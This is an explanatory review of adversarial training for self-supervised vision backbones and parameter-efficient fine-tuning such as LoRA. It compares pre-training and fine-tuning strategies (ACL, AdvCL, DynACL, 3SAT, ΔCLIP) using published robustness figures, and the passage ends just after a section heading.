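# Adversarial training during parameter-efficient fine-tuning of self-supervised models

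## What are self-supervised models, adversarial training and low-rank fine-tuning?

A self-supervised model is a neural network that learns general features from unlabelled data, such as photographs or text, by solving a task built from the data itself. Developers then adapt it to a particular job by training it on a smaller set of labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Like nearly all image classifiers, these networks can make a wrong prediction after a change to the input that is too slight for a person to notice. Adversarial training counters this weakness by training the network on inputs altered in this way. It works fairly well, but it multiplies the computation needed for training and changes weights already learned during a long pre-training run.

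Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) may solve the second problem and partly solve the first. It freezes most of the network's weights and trains only a small number of new or existing ones. The hope is that the network becomes more robust without losing what it learned in pre-training.

### Pre-training on unlabelled data

Masked prediction hides part of each input and trains a network to fill in the gap. He, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied this to images in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. Their method, MAE, cuts an image into 196 square patches and removes 75% of them at random, leaving 49. A large network, the encoder, processes these 49. A much smaller one, the decoder, takes the encoder's output along with placeholders for the missing patches and predicts the missing pixels. The training loss is the mean squared error on the missing patches alone. MAE hides so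 much of the image because neighbouring patches are so similar that a network could fill small gaps by extending lines and textures. BERT, a language model also trained by masked prediction, typically masks only 15% of its input. After pre-training, He and colleagues discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

Contrastive learning relies on comparison instead. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, take each image in a batch and make two altered copies of it by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Their method, SimCLR, passes each copy through the network and then through a small add-on, the projection head, to get a vector *z*. Training pulls the two vectors from one image together and pushes them away from the vectors of every other image in the batch. For two copies *i* and *j* of the same image, the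 loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch. A batch of *N* images yields 2*N* copies, so each pair has 2(*N* − 1) others to stand apart from. The choice of alterations does much of the work. Crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so with cropping alone a network can match copies by their colour histograms and learn little else. Colour distortion removes that shortcut. The projection head, like MAE's decoder, goes once pre-training is over.

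What remains in both cases is the backbone: the pre-trained network without its task-specific output layer.

### Adapting the backbone

Linear probing, the lightest way to use a backbone, freezes it and trains a single linear layer on its output. The layer's accuracy depends on how well the frozen features separate the classes, so researchers use linear probing to test feature quality. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) calls it a standard protocol for self-supervised methods. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while partial fine-tuning trains the last few layers and freezes the rest.

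Kaiming He and colleagues measured all of these on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, with a 24-block vision transformer (a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches). Linear probing of the MAE backbone reached 73.5% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 84.9%. Training just the last block along with the classifier reached 81.0%, which closed about two-thirds of the gap. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, beat MAE at linear probing but lost to it once at least one block was trained too. A ranking of pre-trained models under one kind of adaptation therefore may not hold under another, which makes it harder to choose a backbone for a method that trains only a small part of it.

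Authors use the word "partial" in different ways. *Adversarial Robustness* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses it for training a classifier while every pre-trained weight stays fixed, which is closer to linear probing.

### Adversarial examples and training on them

An adversarial example is an input altered within a small fixed limit so that the model gets it wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, define it formally for an image *x* that a classifier correctly assigns to class *c*. An adversarial example is then any valid image *z* within distance ε of *x* for which the classifier gives its highest score to a class other than *c*.

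The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Most work on images measures distance with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. With a budget of 8/255, all the red, green and blue values in an image may change at once, each by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Budgets vary with the dataset (Croce and Hein tested an ImageNet model at 4/255), and robustness figures at different budgets are not comparable.

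Ordinary training offers no protection against such changes. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a network in the normal way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The network correctly classified 95.01% of unaltered test images, but 0.00% after an attack with a budget of 8/255.

Adversarial training tackles this by changing the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

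$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label, δ for the change to the image and *L* for the loss. The inner part searches for the change within the budget that makes the loss largest, and the outer part searches for weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average. With δ fixed at zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

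Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a real network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random δ inside the budget and repeats one step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\right)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, not the gradient's size, so every value moves by the full step α. Clipping then brings any value that has exceeded the budget ε back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the name. Mądry and colleagues used α = 2 and ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. Suppose a pixel's red value is 120 and the random start has shifted it to 123. If the gradient is positive each time, the first two steps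 take it to 125 and then 127. The third would take it to 129, but clipping reduces it to 128. The network's weights do not change during these steps.

After the attack finishes, training updates the weights as usual, using the altered image instead of the original. Under Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the true worst case gives a direction that lowers the min-max objective. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, which are not fully smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. The justification is therefore mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues observed that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. They also found that small networks trained against PGD could collapse into predicting the same class for every image, even where ordinary training on clean images gave an accurate classifier. How far this effect of network size carries over to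 a large frozen network with a small trainable part is an open question, since the frozen weights still do most of the computation.

Training against PGD is slow because each PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient with respect to the image. The weight update needs one more pair of passes, which is all that an ordinary training step needs. Training against *K*-step PGD therefore takes about *K* + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or about eleven times as much for PGD-10. Shafahi and colleagues and *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) both give this figure. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, put the slowdown at *K* times, which leaves out the weight update's own pass. In Shafahi and colleagues' comparison, seven-step training took 5,418 minutes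 against 780 for ordinary training, or 6.9 times as long, which is roughly consistent with either estimate.

Some variants of adversarial training need less computation than full PGD training. Shafahi and colleagues compute the gradients for the image and the weights in the same backward pass, and repeat each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up. Wong and colleagues perturb the image in a single large step from a random starting point, so training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Both report robustness close to that of full PGD training on CIFAR-10, although the single-step method can fail abruptly.

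Chen, Liu and colleagues describe how the min-max problem can be used in either the pre-training or the fine-tuning of a self-supervised model. In adversarial pre-training, *L* is the loss on the self-supervised task, so no labels are needed. In adversarial fine-tuning, *L* is the classification loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts either the new classifier alone or both the classifier and the backbone. Parameter-efficient methods adjust fewer weights in the minimisation and leave the maximisation unchanged.

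### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. The name of the attack matters because a failed attack proves little: a stronger one might have succeeded on the same image. Every robust accuracy from an attack is in effect an upper bound on the true value. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy was 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD-20. (The clean figure is well below the 95% or so that ordinary training reaches, the usual price of this kind of training.)

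Taking more steps does not fix all of PGD's faults. Croce and Hein trace its failures partly to the fixed step size, which strongly affects the result and which a careless evaluator can set badly. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, also causes problems. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant could therefore make it score much better against PGD without changing any of its predictions. Evaluators also tend to rely on one attack, even though different attacks succeed on different images.

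AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. The other two are FAB, which searches for the smallest change to the image that flips the prediction, and Square Attack, which uses random search and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so robust accuracy under AutoAttack can never exceed robust accuracy under any one of them.

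AutoAttack measured 44.04% robust accuracy on the Mądry network, compared with the published 47.04%. Across 49 models with deterministic defences, it gave a lower figure than the original paper in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. One model fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. The large drops were mostly in unusual defences, while models that used straightforward adversarial training tended to lose a few points. Many differences between fine-tuning methods are about that small, so comparing a PGD figure from one paper with an AutoAttack figure from another doesn't establish which method is more robust. AutoAttack is still widely used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a popular benchmark and cites its fixed settings, convergence checks and mix of attacks as strengths.

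### Low-rank adaptation and other small updates

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the PEFT method that comes up most often in this field. A neural network consists largely of weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector *x* into an output vector. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze such a matrix $W_0$, of size *d* × *k*, and train a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

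*B* has size *d* × *r* and *A* has size *r* × *k*, where the rank *r* is far smaller than *d* or *k*. The product *BA* has the same size as $W_0$, so the correction can change every entry of the matrix, but not independently. For any input, the correction to the layer's output is a weighted sum of the *r* columns of *B*, so it lies in a space of at most *r* dimensions.

*A* starts with random values and *B* with zeros, so their product is zero and training begins from exactly the pre-trained network. If both started at zero, neither would change, because the gradient for each matrix contains the other as a factor. Hu and colleagues also multiply *BA* by a constant divided by *r*, which reduces the need to retune the training settings when the rank changes. After training, they can add *BA* to $W_0$ and store the sum, so the adapted network runs no slower than the original. Subtracting *BA*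 restores the old weights.

For a *d* × *k* matrix, LoRA with rank *r* trains *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as typical for a language model. With those values, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for a square matrix with about 16.8 million entries, or 0.4% as many. The vision transformer that He and colleagues tested has a width of 1,024, so the figure at rank 8 is 1.6%. The same rank is therefore a proportionally larger update in a narrower network. The share for the whole network also depends on which matrices receive a correction.

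LoRA is based on the assumption that adapting a network to a new task requires changes in only a few directions. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, a language model whose full rank is as high as 12,288. Their experiments used ordinary training on language tasks. Learning to resist attacks may require a different and larger change, and their results give no reason to assume that this change is also low-rank. In *FullLoRA*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) apply LoRA to vision transformers to make them more resistant to attacks.

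The other families of PEFT differ in where they put the trainable weights:

- Adapters are small extra layers inside the network, and because they run in sequence with the existing layers they slow it down somewhat.
- Prompt methods leave the network alone and train extra values at its input, such as additional vectors in the sequence that a transformer processes.
- Selective methods add nothing and train a chosen part of the existing weights, for instance the bias terms, the last layers or a scattered set of individual entries.

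A selective method with scattered entries is close to the reverse of LoRA: it changes few weights, but changes each of them freely.

### Forgetting features, forgetting robustness and overfitting

Claims that a method "prevents forgetting" or "reduces overfitting" can refer to quite different failures. Catastrophic forgetting usually means a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. For a self-supervised backbone, this means losing its general features. After fine-tuning on ten kinds of object, for example, it may be worse at telling apart a hundred others. Comparing linear probe results on other data before and after fine-tuning would show the loss, whether or not anyone had attacked the model.

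A backbone can also lose robustness it gained from earlier adversarial training. This loss cannot occur in an ordinarily trained network whose robust accuracy is already zero. Chen, Liu and colleagues found that robustness from adversarial pre-training carried over to the fine-tuned model only "to some extent", and that adversarial fine-tuning contributed more of the final robustness. TWINS, a method that Yuan and colleagues cite, aims to keep a pre-trained model's robustness while the model learns a new task. Detecting a loss of robustness requires comparing robust accuracy before and after fine-tuning under the same attack and budget.

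In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising as adversarial training continues, while robust accuracy on new images stalls or falls. Comparing robust accuracy on training and test images at the same point in training reveals this gap. Robust overfitting involves no earlier task, so it can occur even in a network that started from random weights. A small update might reduce it simply because the update has less freedom to fit the training set, so higher robust accuracy on test images with PEFT does not by itself show that the backbone kept its features.

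Catastrophic overfitting has a similar name but is a failure of one-step adversarial training. Wong and colleagues caused it on CIFAR-10 by increasing the step size to 16/255. The trained network had 86.05% accuracy on clean images but 0.00% under PGD attack, because it had fitted only the one-step attack. With a step size of 10/255, the same training method gave 46.06% accuracy under PGD.

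## Why is adversarial training often moved from pre-training to fine-tuning?

Developers who use adversarial training usually leave it until fine-tuning. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet et al., 2025) observes that nearly all widely used models in public repositories are non-robust, and that developers often treat robustness as something to add downstream. The main reason is the extra compute that adversarial pre-training needs. Without labels, an attack also has no clear target, and ordinary fine-tuning can erase whatever robustness pre-training produced. Experiments support the practice fairly well when developers retrain the whole backbone, but much less well when they freeze it.

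### The case for waiting

The roughly elevenfold cost of training against PGD-10 applies to every image in the corpus. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with their captions, learned from more than 400 million image-caption pairs, according to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026). One ordinary pass over 400 million images takes 400 million pairs of forward and backward passes, and ten-step PGD raises this to 4.4 billion. An adversarial pass over the 1.3 million images of ImageNet takes about 14 million. (Captions are a kind of supervision, so CLIP is not self-supervised in the strict sense, but the arithmetic is the same for any backbone with a corpus of this size.)

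Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) say in *Double Visual Defense* that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times more computation. They say this is why TeCoA and FARE, two earlier methods for making CLIP robust, fine-tune the pre-trained model on ImageNet.

Ordinary pre-training on more data is a poor substitute for adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) reports attacks on 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times more data lowered the attacks' success rate by only 3.2% on average, compared with 13.4% for ten times more parameters.

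The missing labels cause a different problem. Without them, an attack can only raise the loss on the pre-training task. In contrastive learning, this means making the network represent two copies of one photograph differently. A perturbation that separates two copies of a cat picture need not push either of them towards "dog", so a network that resists it may still confuse cats with dogs under attack. In *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Luo, Wang and Wang (2023) expect some robustness to be lost because pre-training separates individual images, while the final test separates classes.

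*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports, however, that adversarial fine-tuning of vision-language models with class labels tends to overfit the training data, while label-free versions fail to target the meaningful content of images. It addresses both problems by guiding the attack with detailed captions. The lack of labels during pre-training is therefore a weaker reason to postpone adversarial training than its high compute requirements.

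Ordinary fine-tuning also tends to undo robustness. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), a study of 231 models and seven fine-tuning methods, attributes the loss to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can change. The model learns them because they improve its accuracy. A developer could therefore spend compute on adversarial pre-training and lose the benefit when someone fine-tunes the backbone in the usual way.

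### Three kinds of pre-training and four kinds of fine-tuning

*Adversarial Robustness*, the 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues, was the first to compare these choices. It trained a ResNet-50v2, a standard convolutional network, on three self-supervised tasks. In Selfie, patches of an image are hidden and the network picks which one belongs in a given gap. In Rotation, the image is turned by a multiple of 90 degrees and the network predicts the angle. In Jigsaw, pieces of the image are shuffled and the network predicts the permutation.

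For each task, they compared no pre-training, ordinary pre-training and adversarial pre-training. They then fine-tuned on clean or adversarial images, with the pre-trained weights either frozen or updated. Training used PGD-10 and testing used PGD-20, both with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent. For full adversarial fine-tuning, it also gives the number of epochs in brackets.

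| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full, clean | 94.24 / 0.00 | 94.24 / 0.00 | 94.24 / 0.00 |
| None | Full, adversarial | 84.72 / 47.22 (99) | 84.72 / 47.22 (99) | 84.72 / 47.22 (99) |
| Ordinary | Full, clean | 95.09 / 0.00 | 95.45 / 0.00 | 93.93 / 0.00 |
| Ordinary | Full, adversarial | 85.56 / 50.42 (60) | 86.66 / 50.95 (45) | 85.18 / 50.94 (46) |
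| Adversarial | Frozen backbone, clean | 78.93 / 6.30 | 86.83 / 18.22 | 80.47 / 2.68 |
| Adversarial | Frozen backbone, adversarial | 74.30 / 37.65 | 82.32 / 45.10 | 72.76 / 32.59 |
| Adversarial | Full, clean | 94.69 / 0.00 | 94.79 / 0.00 | 93.06 / 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Full, adversarial | 86.02 / 51.05 (50) | 85.66 / 50.40 (46) | 84.50 / 49.61 (48) |

Full fine-tuning on clean data reduced the robust accuracy of every adversarially pre-trained backbone to 0.00% on all three tasks, the same as for a network never trained on adversarial examples.

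Full adversarial fine-tuning gave roughly the same result whether the pre-training before it was adversarial or ordinary. The paper's headline gain of 3.83 points in robust accuracy compares adversarial pre-training on Selfie (51.05%) with no pre-training at all (47.22%). Ordinary pre-training on Selfie already reached 50.42%, so making it adversarial added only 0.63 points. Adversarial pre-training lowered robust accuracy by 0.55 points with Rotation and 1.33 with Jigsaw, and it also lowered clean accuracy in both cases. Differences of this size may be noise. The paper reports the robust accuracy for adversarial pre-training on Jigsaw as 49.61% in one place and 48.83% in another, a discrepancy larger than the 0.63-point gain with Selfie.

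The table supports Chen and colleagues' view that most of the robustness comes from adversarial fine-tuning, but gives little support to their claim that adversarial pre-training makes fine-tuning faster. Adversarially and ordinarily pre-trained networks both needed about half as many epochs as networks that started from random weights. Adversarial pre-training had a lower count than ordinary pre-training only for Selfie (50 versus 60). Its count was slightly higher for Rotation (46 versus 45) and Jigsaw (48 versus 46). The counts seem to show when the best checkpoint occurred in a 100-epoch schedule, so a difference of one or two epochs means little. They also exclude the compute used for pre-training.

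The setup limits how far these results generalize. Both stages used the CIFAR-10 training images, so pre-training lacked the additional data that usually motivates it. In a separate test, robust accuracy after full adversarial fine-tuning rose from 49.64% to 50.61% when the pre-training set grew from 30,000 to 150,000 images. Only the first three blocks of the network were transferred, and the rest started from random weights, so the "frozen" setting presumably trained more than a linear layer. The paper also reports no results for a frozen backbone with ordinary pre-training, which would have isolated what adversarial pre-training contributes when the backbone cannot change.

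Attacks on the three fine-tuned networks succeeded on partly different images. Averaging the networks' predictions produced a larger gain, raising robust accuracy to 54.64% with 86.04% clean accuracy, but it took about three times as much computation.

### The case for paying once

A robust backbone can serve many tasks. Suppose ordinary pre-training takes *P* units of compute, ordinary fine-tuning on one task takes *F*, and PGD with *K* steps multiplies either amount by *K* + 1. Adversarial pre-training then adds *KP* once, while adversarial fine-tuning adds *KF* for every task, so adversarial pre-training adds less compute in total once the number of tasks exceeds *P*/*F*. If pre-training is one pass over 400 million images and fine-tuning is one pass over ImageNet, that is a little over 300 tasks. A single company may never have that many, but the users of a popular public backbone easily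 could.

The calculation only holds if users can skip adversarial fine-tuning. The natural way to do so is to freeze the backbone and train a linear layer on clean images, which takes little compute and leaves the robust weights unchanged. In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) make this argument and add that a robust backbone loses much of its advantage if every user has to retrain all of its weights adversarially. Freezing the backbone works only if pre-training alone provides enough robustness. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it provided between 3% and 18%, and contrastive methods have since raised that considerably.

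*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (ACL; Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) adds adversarial attacks to SimCLR. The method makes two altered copies of each image, as in SimCLR. PGD then perturbs both copies to maximise the contrastive loss, so that the network's representations of them differ as much as possible. Training minimises the sum of the losses on the clean pair and the perturbed pair.

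The network uses the same weights for clean and perturbed images except in its batch normalisation layers, which rescale features according to their average and spread. The two kinds of image have different statistics, so a single set of these layers fits neither well. Sharing one set reduced robust accuracy after fine-tuning from 52.82% to 40.10%.

Jiang and colleagues compared starting points for full adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network. Robust accuracy under PGD was 49.36% from random weights, 49.97% from ordinary SimCLR and 52.82% from ACL. Clean accuracy was 79.90%, 81.57% and 82.19%, respectively. Ordinary pre-training hardly improved robust accuracy, and the adversarial part provided most of the gain, which is nearly the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found. The contrastive task may explain the difference, because it directly trains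 the network to keep its features the same when the input changes, but the two studies also used different networks and fine-tuning losses.

ACL helped most when labels were scarce. With labels for 1% of the training images, it reached 50.67% robust accuracy, compared with 30.46% for UAT++, an earlier semi-supervised method.

With the backbone frozen, a linear layer reached 30.31% robust accuracy when trained on clean images and 44.22% when trained on adversarial images. Both results used the normalisation layers for perturbed images. Switching to the normalisation layers for clean images raised the clean accuracy of the linear layer trained on clean images from 79.76% to 91.02%, but cut its robust accuracy to 0.20%, even though the convolutional weights were unchanged. A few normalisation parameters can evidently determine whether the robustness in a backbone is usable.

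Fan and colleagues designed AdvCL so that the ordinary linear layer would be sufficient. They attack the original image instead of its cropped and recoloured copies, because a real attacker would perturb the whole image. This change produced most of the improvement in their tests, raising robust accuracy under PGD from 42.48% with two perturbed copies to 50.19% with one perturbed original alongside two clean copies. They also give the network an extra view containing only the image's high-frequency component, which is its fine detail.

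To make up for the missing labels, AdvCL clusters the training images by the features that another pre-trained network extracts from them, and uses each image's cluster as its pseudo-label. The adversarial loss then includes a classification task that resembles the downstream one. Robust accuracy was 50.45% for the full method and 48.89% without the pseudo-labels.

Those figures come from PGD-20. Under AutoAttack, the same frozen backbone and linear layer had an accuracy of 42.57%, almost eight points lower. After full adversarial fine-tuning, the gap was only three points (52.77% under PGD-20 and 49.77% under AutoAttack), so PGD-20 makes freezing the backbone to save compute look more robust than it is.

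Fan and colleagues also tested the argument for adversarially training a backbone once and reusing it on other datasets. They pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and moved to STL-10, another set of ten object classes. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 25.74% with a frozen backbone and an ordinary linear layer, and 34.70% with full adversarial fine-tuning. Reusing the backbone avoided a second round of adversarial training but lowered robust accuracy by about nine points.

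Luo and colleagues, who proposed DynACL, attribute much of the remaining weakness to the image alterations that contrastive learning depends on. Strong cropping and colour distortion help the network learn general features, but they also make the training images very different from the test images, and robustness around a distorted image carries over poorly to a normal one. They measured a gap between training and test images six times as large as with the mild alterations used in supervised adversarial training. Extreme crops can even turn images from two classes into the same black or white square.

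A fixed compromise did not solve the problem. At half strength, robust accuracy was 41.79%, still well below the 46.23% from supervised adversarial training. DynACL instead starts with strong alterations and weakens them as training goes on:

$$s(t) = 1 - \left\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \right\rfloor \cdot \frac{K}{T}$$

Here *s* is the strength of the alterations, *t* is the current epoch, *T* is the total number of epochs, and *K* is the interval between reductions (not the number of PGD steps). With *K* = 50 and *T* = 1,000, the strength falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs. The weight on the adversarial loss increases over the same period. A longer version, DynACL++, then clusters the images by their features and trains adversarially on the cluster labels for about 25 more epochs.

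Luo and colleagues tested each backbone on CIFAR-10 in three ways: with a linear layer trained on clean images, with one trained on adversarial images, and with full adversarial fine-tuning. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent.

| Source of the backbone | Clean linear layer | Adversarial linear layer | Full adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
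| Supervised adversarial training | 84.35 / 46.23 | 83.22 / 47.00 | 80.23 / 48.96 |
| ACL | 79.32 / 37.62 | 76.57 / 40.91 | 82.11 / 49.46 |
| AdvCL, no outside data | 73.23 / 37.46 | 73.15 / 37.28 | 82.31 / 48.58 |
| AdvCL, with ImageNet model | 80.85 / 42.57 | 79.41 / 42.54 | 83.27 / 49.97 |
| DynACL | 77.41 / 45.04 | 72.87 / 45.72 | 81.84 / 50.54 |
| DynACL++ | 79.81 / 46.46 | 78.84 / 47.95 | 81.94 / 50.31 |

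The backbones differ by up to nine points in robust accuracy when they are frozen and only a linear layer is trained on clean data, but by at most two points after full adversarial fine-tuning. The quality of adversarial pre-training therefore matters much more when the backbone is frozen than when it is retrained. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning falls somewhere between these extremes, so the table doesn't show how much it needs a robust backbone.

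AdvCL's scores also depend on outside data. It takes its pseudo-labels from a network trained on ImageNet. When Luo and colleagues replaced this network with one trained on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy with a clean linear layer dropped by five points. Fan and colleagues had found that a similar replacement made almost no difference, but they measured robust accuracy with PGD.

Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, suggest that full adversarial fine-tuning helps largely by adding class information that contrastive pre-training lacked. They adversarially pre-trained backbones with and without labels, then adversarially fine-tuned all the weights. Robustness improved markedly for the label-free contrastive backbones but changed little for those that had used labels from the start. If this explanation is right, some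 adversarial training with labels would remain useful even after very good adversarial pre-training.

Adversarial contrastive pre-training is slow even on small images. On a single RTX 3090 graphics card, Luo and colleagues needed 29.4 hours for DynACL, 32.7 for ACL and 105.0 for AdvCL, all with a ResNet-18. *3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports 14.28 hours on the same type of card.

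Most of the saving comes from running one attack per image where ACL and DynACL run two. The contrastive part of 3SAT still works on altered copies, but its adversarial part trains the network to give the original image and its perturbed version similar features. According to the 3SAT paper, a training step with *K*-step PGD takes 4 + 2*K* units of computation, compared with 4 + 4*K* for DynACL. With the paper's five PGD steps, this is 14 units instead of 24, or about 40% less. The measured saving is larger, but the 29.4 hours for DynACL matches the figure that Luo and colleagues had already published, so the comparison probably didn't use a single machine and codebase.

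An image and its perturbed version look almost identical, so the network can match their features too easily, and training may collapse before the network learns anything useful. Fang and colleagues prevent this by giving the adversarial loss a weight that starts at zero and grows steadily. On CIFAR-100, they also trained for 200 epochs without the adversarial loss first, which raised robust accuracy from 24.96% to 28.04%.

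With a frozen backbone and a linear layer trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, 3SAT reached 49.73% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.14% clean accuracy. At that level, the frozen backbone would roughly match DynACL after full adversarial fine-tuning, which would make a much stronger case for doing adversarial training only once, during pre-training. With full adversarial fine-tuning, the paper reports 66.79% robust and 93.55% clean accuracy for 3SAT.

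These last figures need independent confirmation. The same table lists 55.54% for the best supervised method with the same network, and the other contrastive methods all reach about 50%. Improvements in this field are usually a few points, so a jump of 16 points from a simpler procedure that needs less compute, with almost no loss of clean accuracy, would be extraordinary. The table also contains at least one error. It lists 8.72% for an older method, RoCL, with an adversarial linear layer, where Luo and colleagues report 29.69%; 8.72% is RoCL's score on CIFAR-100 with a clean linear layer. The claim about training time rests on simpler reasoning and is easier to believe.

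### Adversarial pre-training at web scale

All of these contrastive experiments used small images and small networks. In 2025, Wang and colleagues worked at a much larger scale, training a CLIP model adversarially from the start on DataComp-1B, a web collection of roughly a billion image-caption pairs. Captions take the place of labels in the attack, which perturbs each image so that it appears to match the wrong caption.

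Training used weak attacks and small images for as long as possible to save compute. It began with 112 × 112 pixel images and two PGD steps, moved to 224 × 224 with three steps, and finished at 336 × 336 with four. The text encoder had already been trained without adversarial examples and stayed frozen.

Without any training on ImageNet labels, the resulting model, ΔCLIP, correctly classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet images and 60.0% under attack at a budget of 4/255. OpenAI's CLIP had 76.6% clean accuracy and 0% under the same attack. The strongest versions of TeCoA and FARE, which both adapt OpenAI's model by adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, reached 42.5% and 35.4% under attack.

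The difference was wider on images unlike those used for fine-tuning. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, ΔCLIP had 81.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 41.9% for TeCoA and 40.7% for FARE. Its clean accuracy was 91.3%, slightly above OpenAI's 89.1%, while TeCoA and FARE had fallen to 74.4% and 80.2%. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* likewise argues that adversarial fine-tuning on a stand-in classification dataset weakens CLIP's image encoder because the procedure differs so much from pre-training.

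This is the best evidence for adversarial pre-training so far, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training stage. ΔCLIP is a larger network than the TeCoA and FARE models, takes larger images, and learned from more data with better captions. Any of these could account for part of its lead. A fair test would pre-train two copies of the same architecture on the same billion images, one ordinarily and one adversarially, then use the computation saved by ordinary pre-training to fine-tune that copy adversarially.

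Postponing adversarial training until fine-tuning can also make training fail, although this did not happen in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Wang and colleagues tried adversarial training while connecting CLIP to a language model, and an ordinary CLIP encoder produced a "completely crashed model". With ΔCLIP, the same procedure worked and added further robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues found similar failures in image classification when they applied full adversarial fine-tuning to six non-robust backbones, two of them CLIP encoders. With a Swin transformer and a perturbation budget of 4/255, clean accuracy on a dataset of aircraft types was 7.70% and robust accuracy was 4.80%. Strong perturbations at the start seem to keep the network from learning the new task, as validation accuracy on this dataset stayed below 5% for more than 30 epochs.

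One solution is to begin fine-tuning with clean images and gradually raise the perturbation budget to its target. On the aircraft images, this brought the Swin transformer to 73.80% clean and 32.00% robust accuracy. On Caltech, an easier dataset of varied objects, the schedule raised clean accuracy from 79.97% with a fixed budget to 85.43%, while robust accuracy fell slightly from 57.16% to 56.39%. At least some of the failures that seem to require adversarial pre-training therefore come from the way fine-tuning begins, and a developer can fix those without changing pre-training.

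## What does a model forget when it is fine-tuned on adversarial examples?

A backbone can lose part of what it learned in pre-training when it is fine-tuned on adversarial examples, and it usually loses more than it would in ordinary fine-tuning. The clearest evidence comes from CLIP, whose average clean accuracy across 16 datasets fell in one comparison by 5 points after ordinary fine-tuning and by 13 points after adversarial fine-tuning. Some of the largest losses are on satellite photographs and makes of car, which look little like most of the fine-tuning images. Methods that keep the network's features or predictions close to the originals avoid roughly half of the loss or more. There is much less evidence for backbones pre-trained without captions or labels.

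### Why adversarial examples might cause more forgetting

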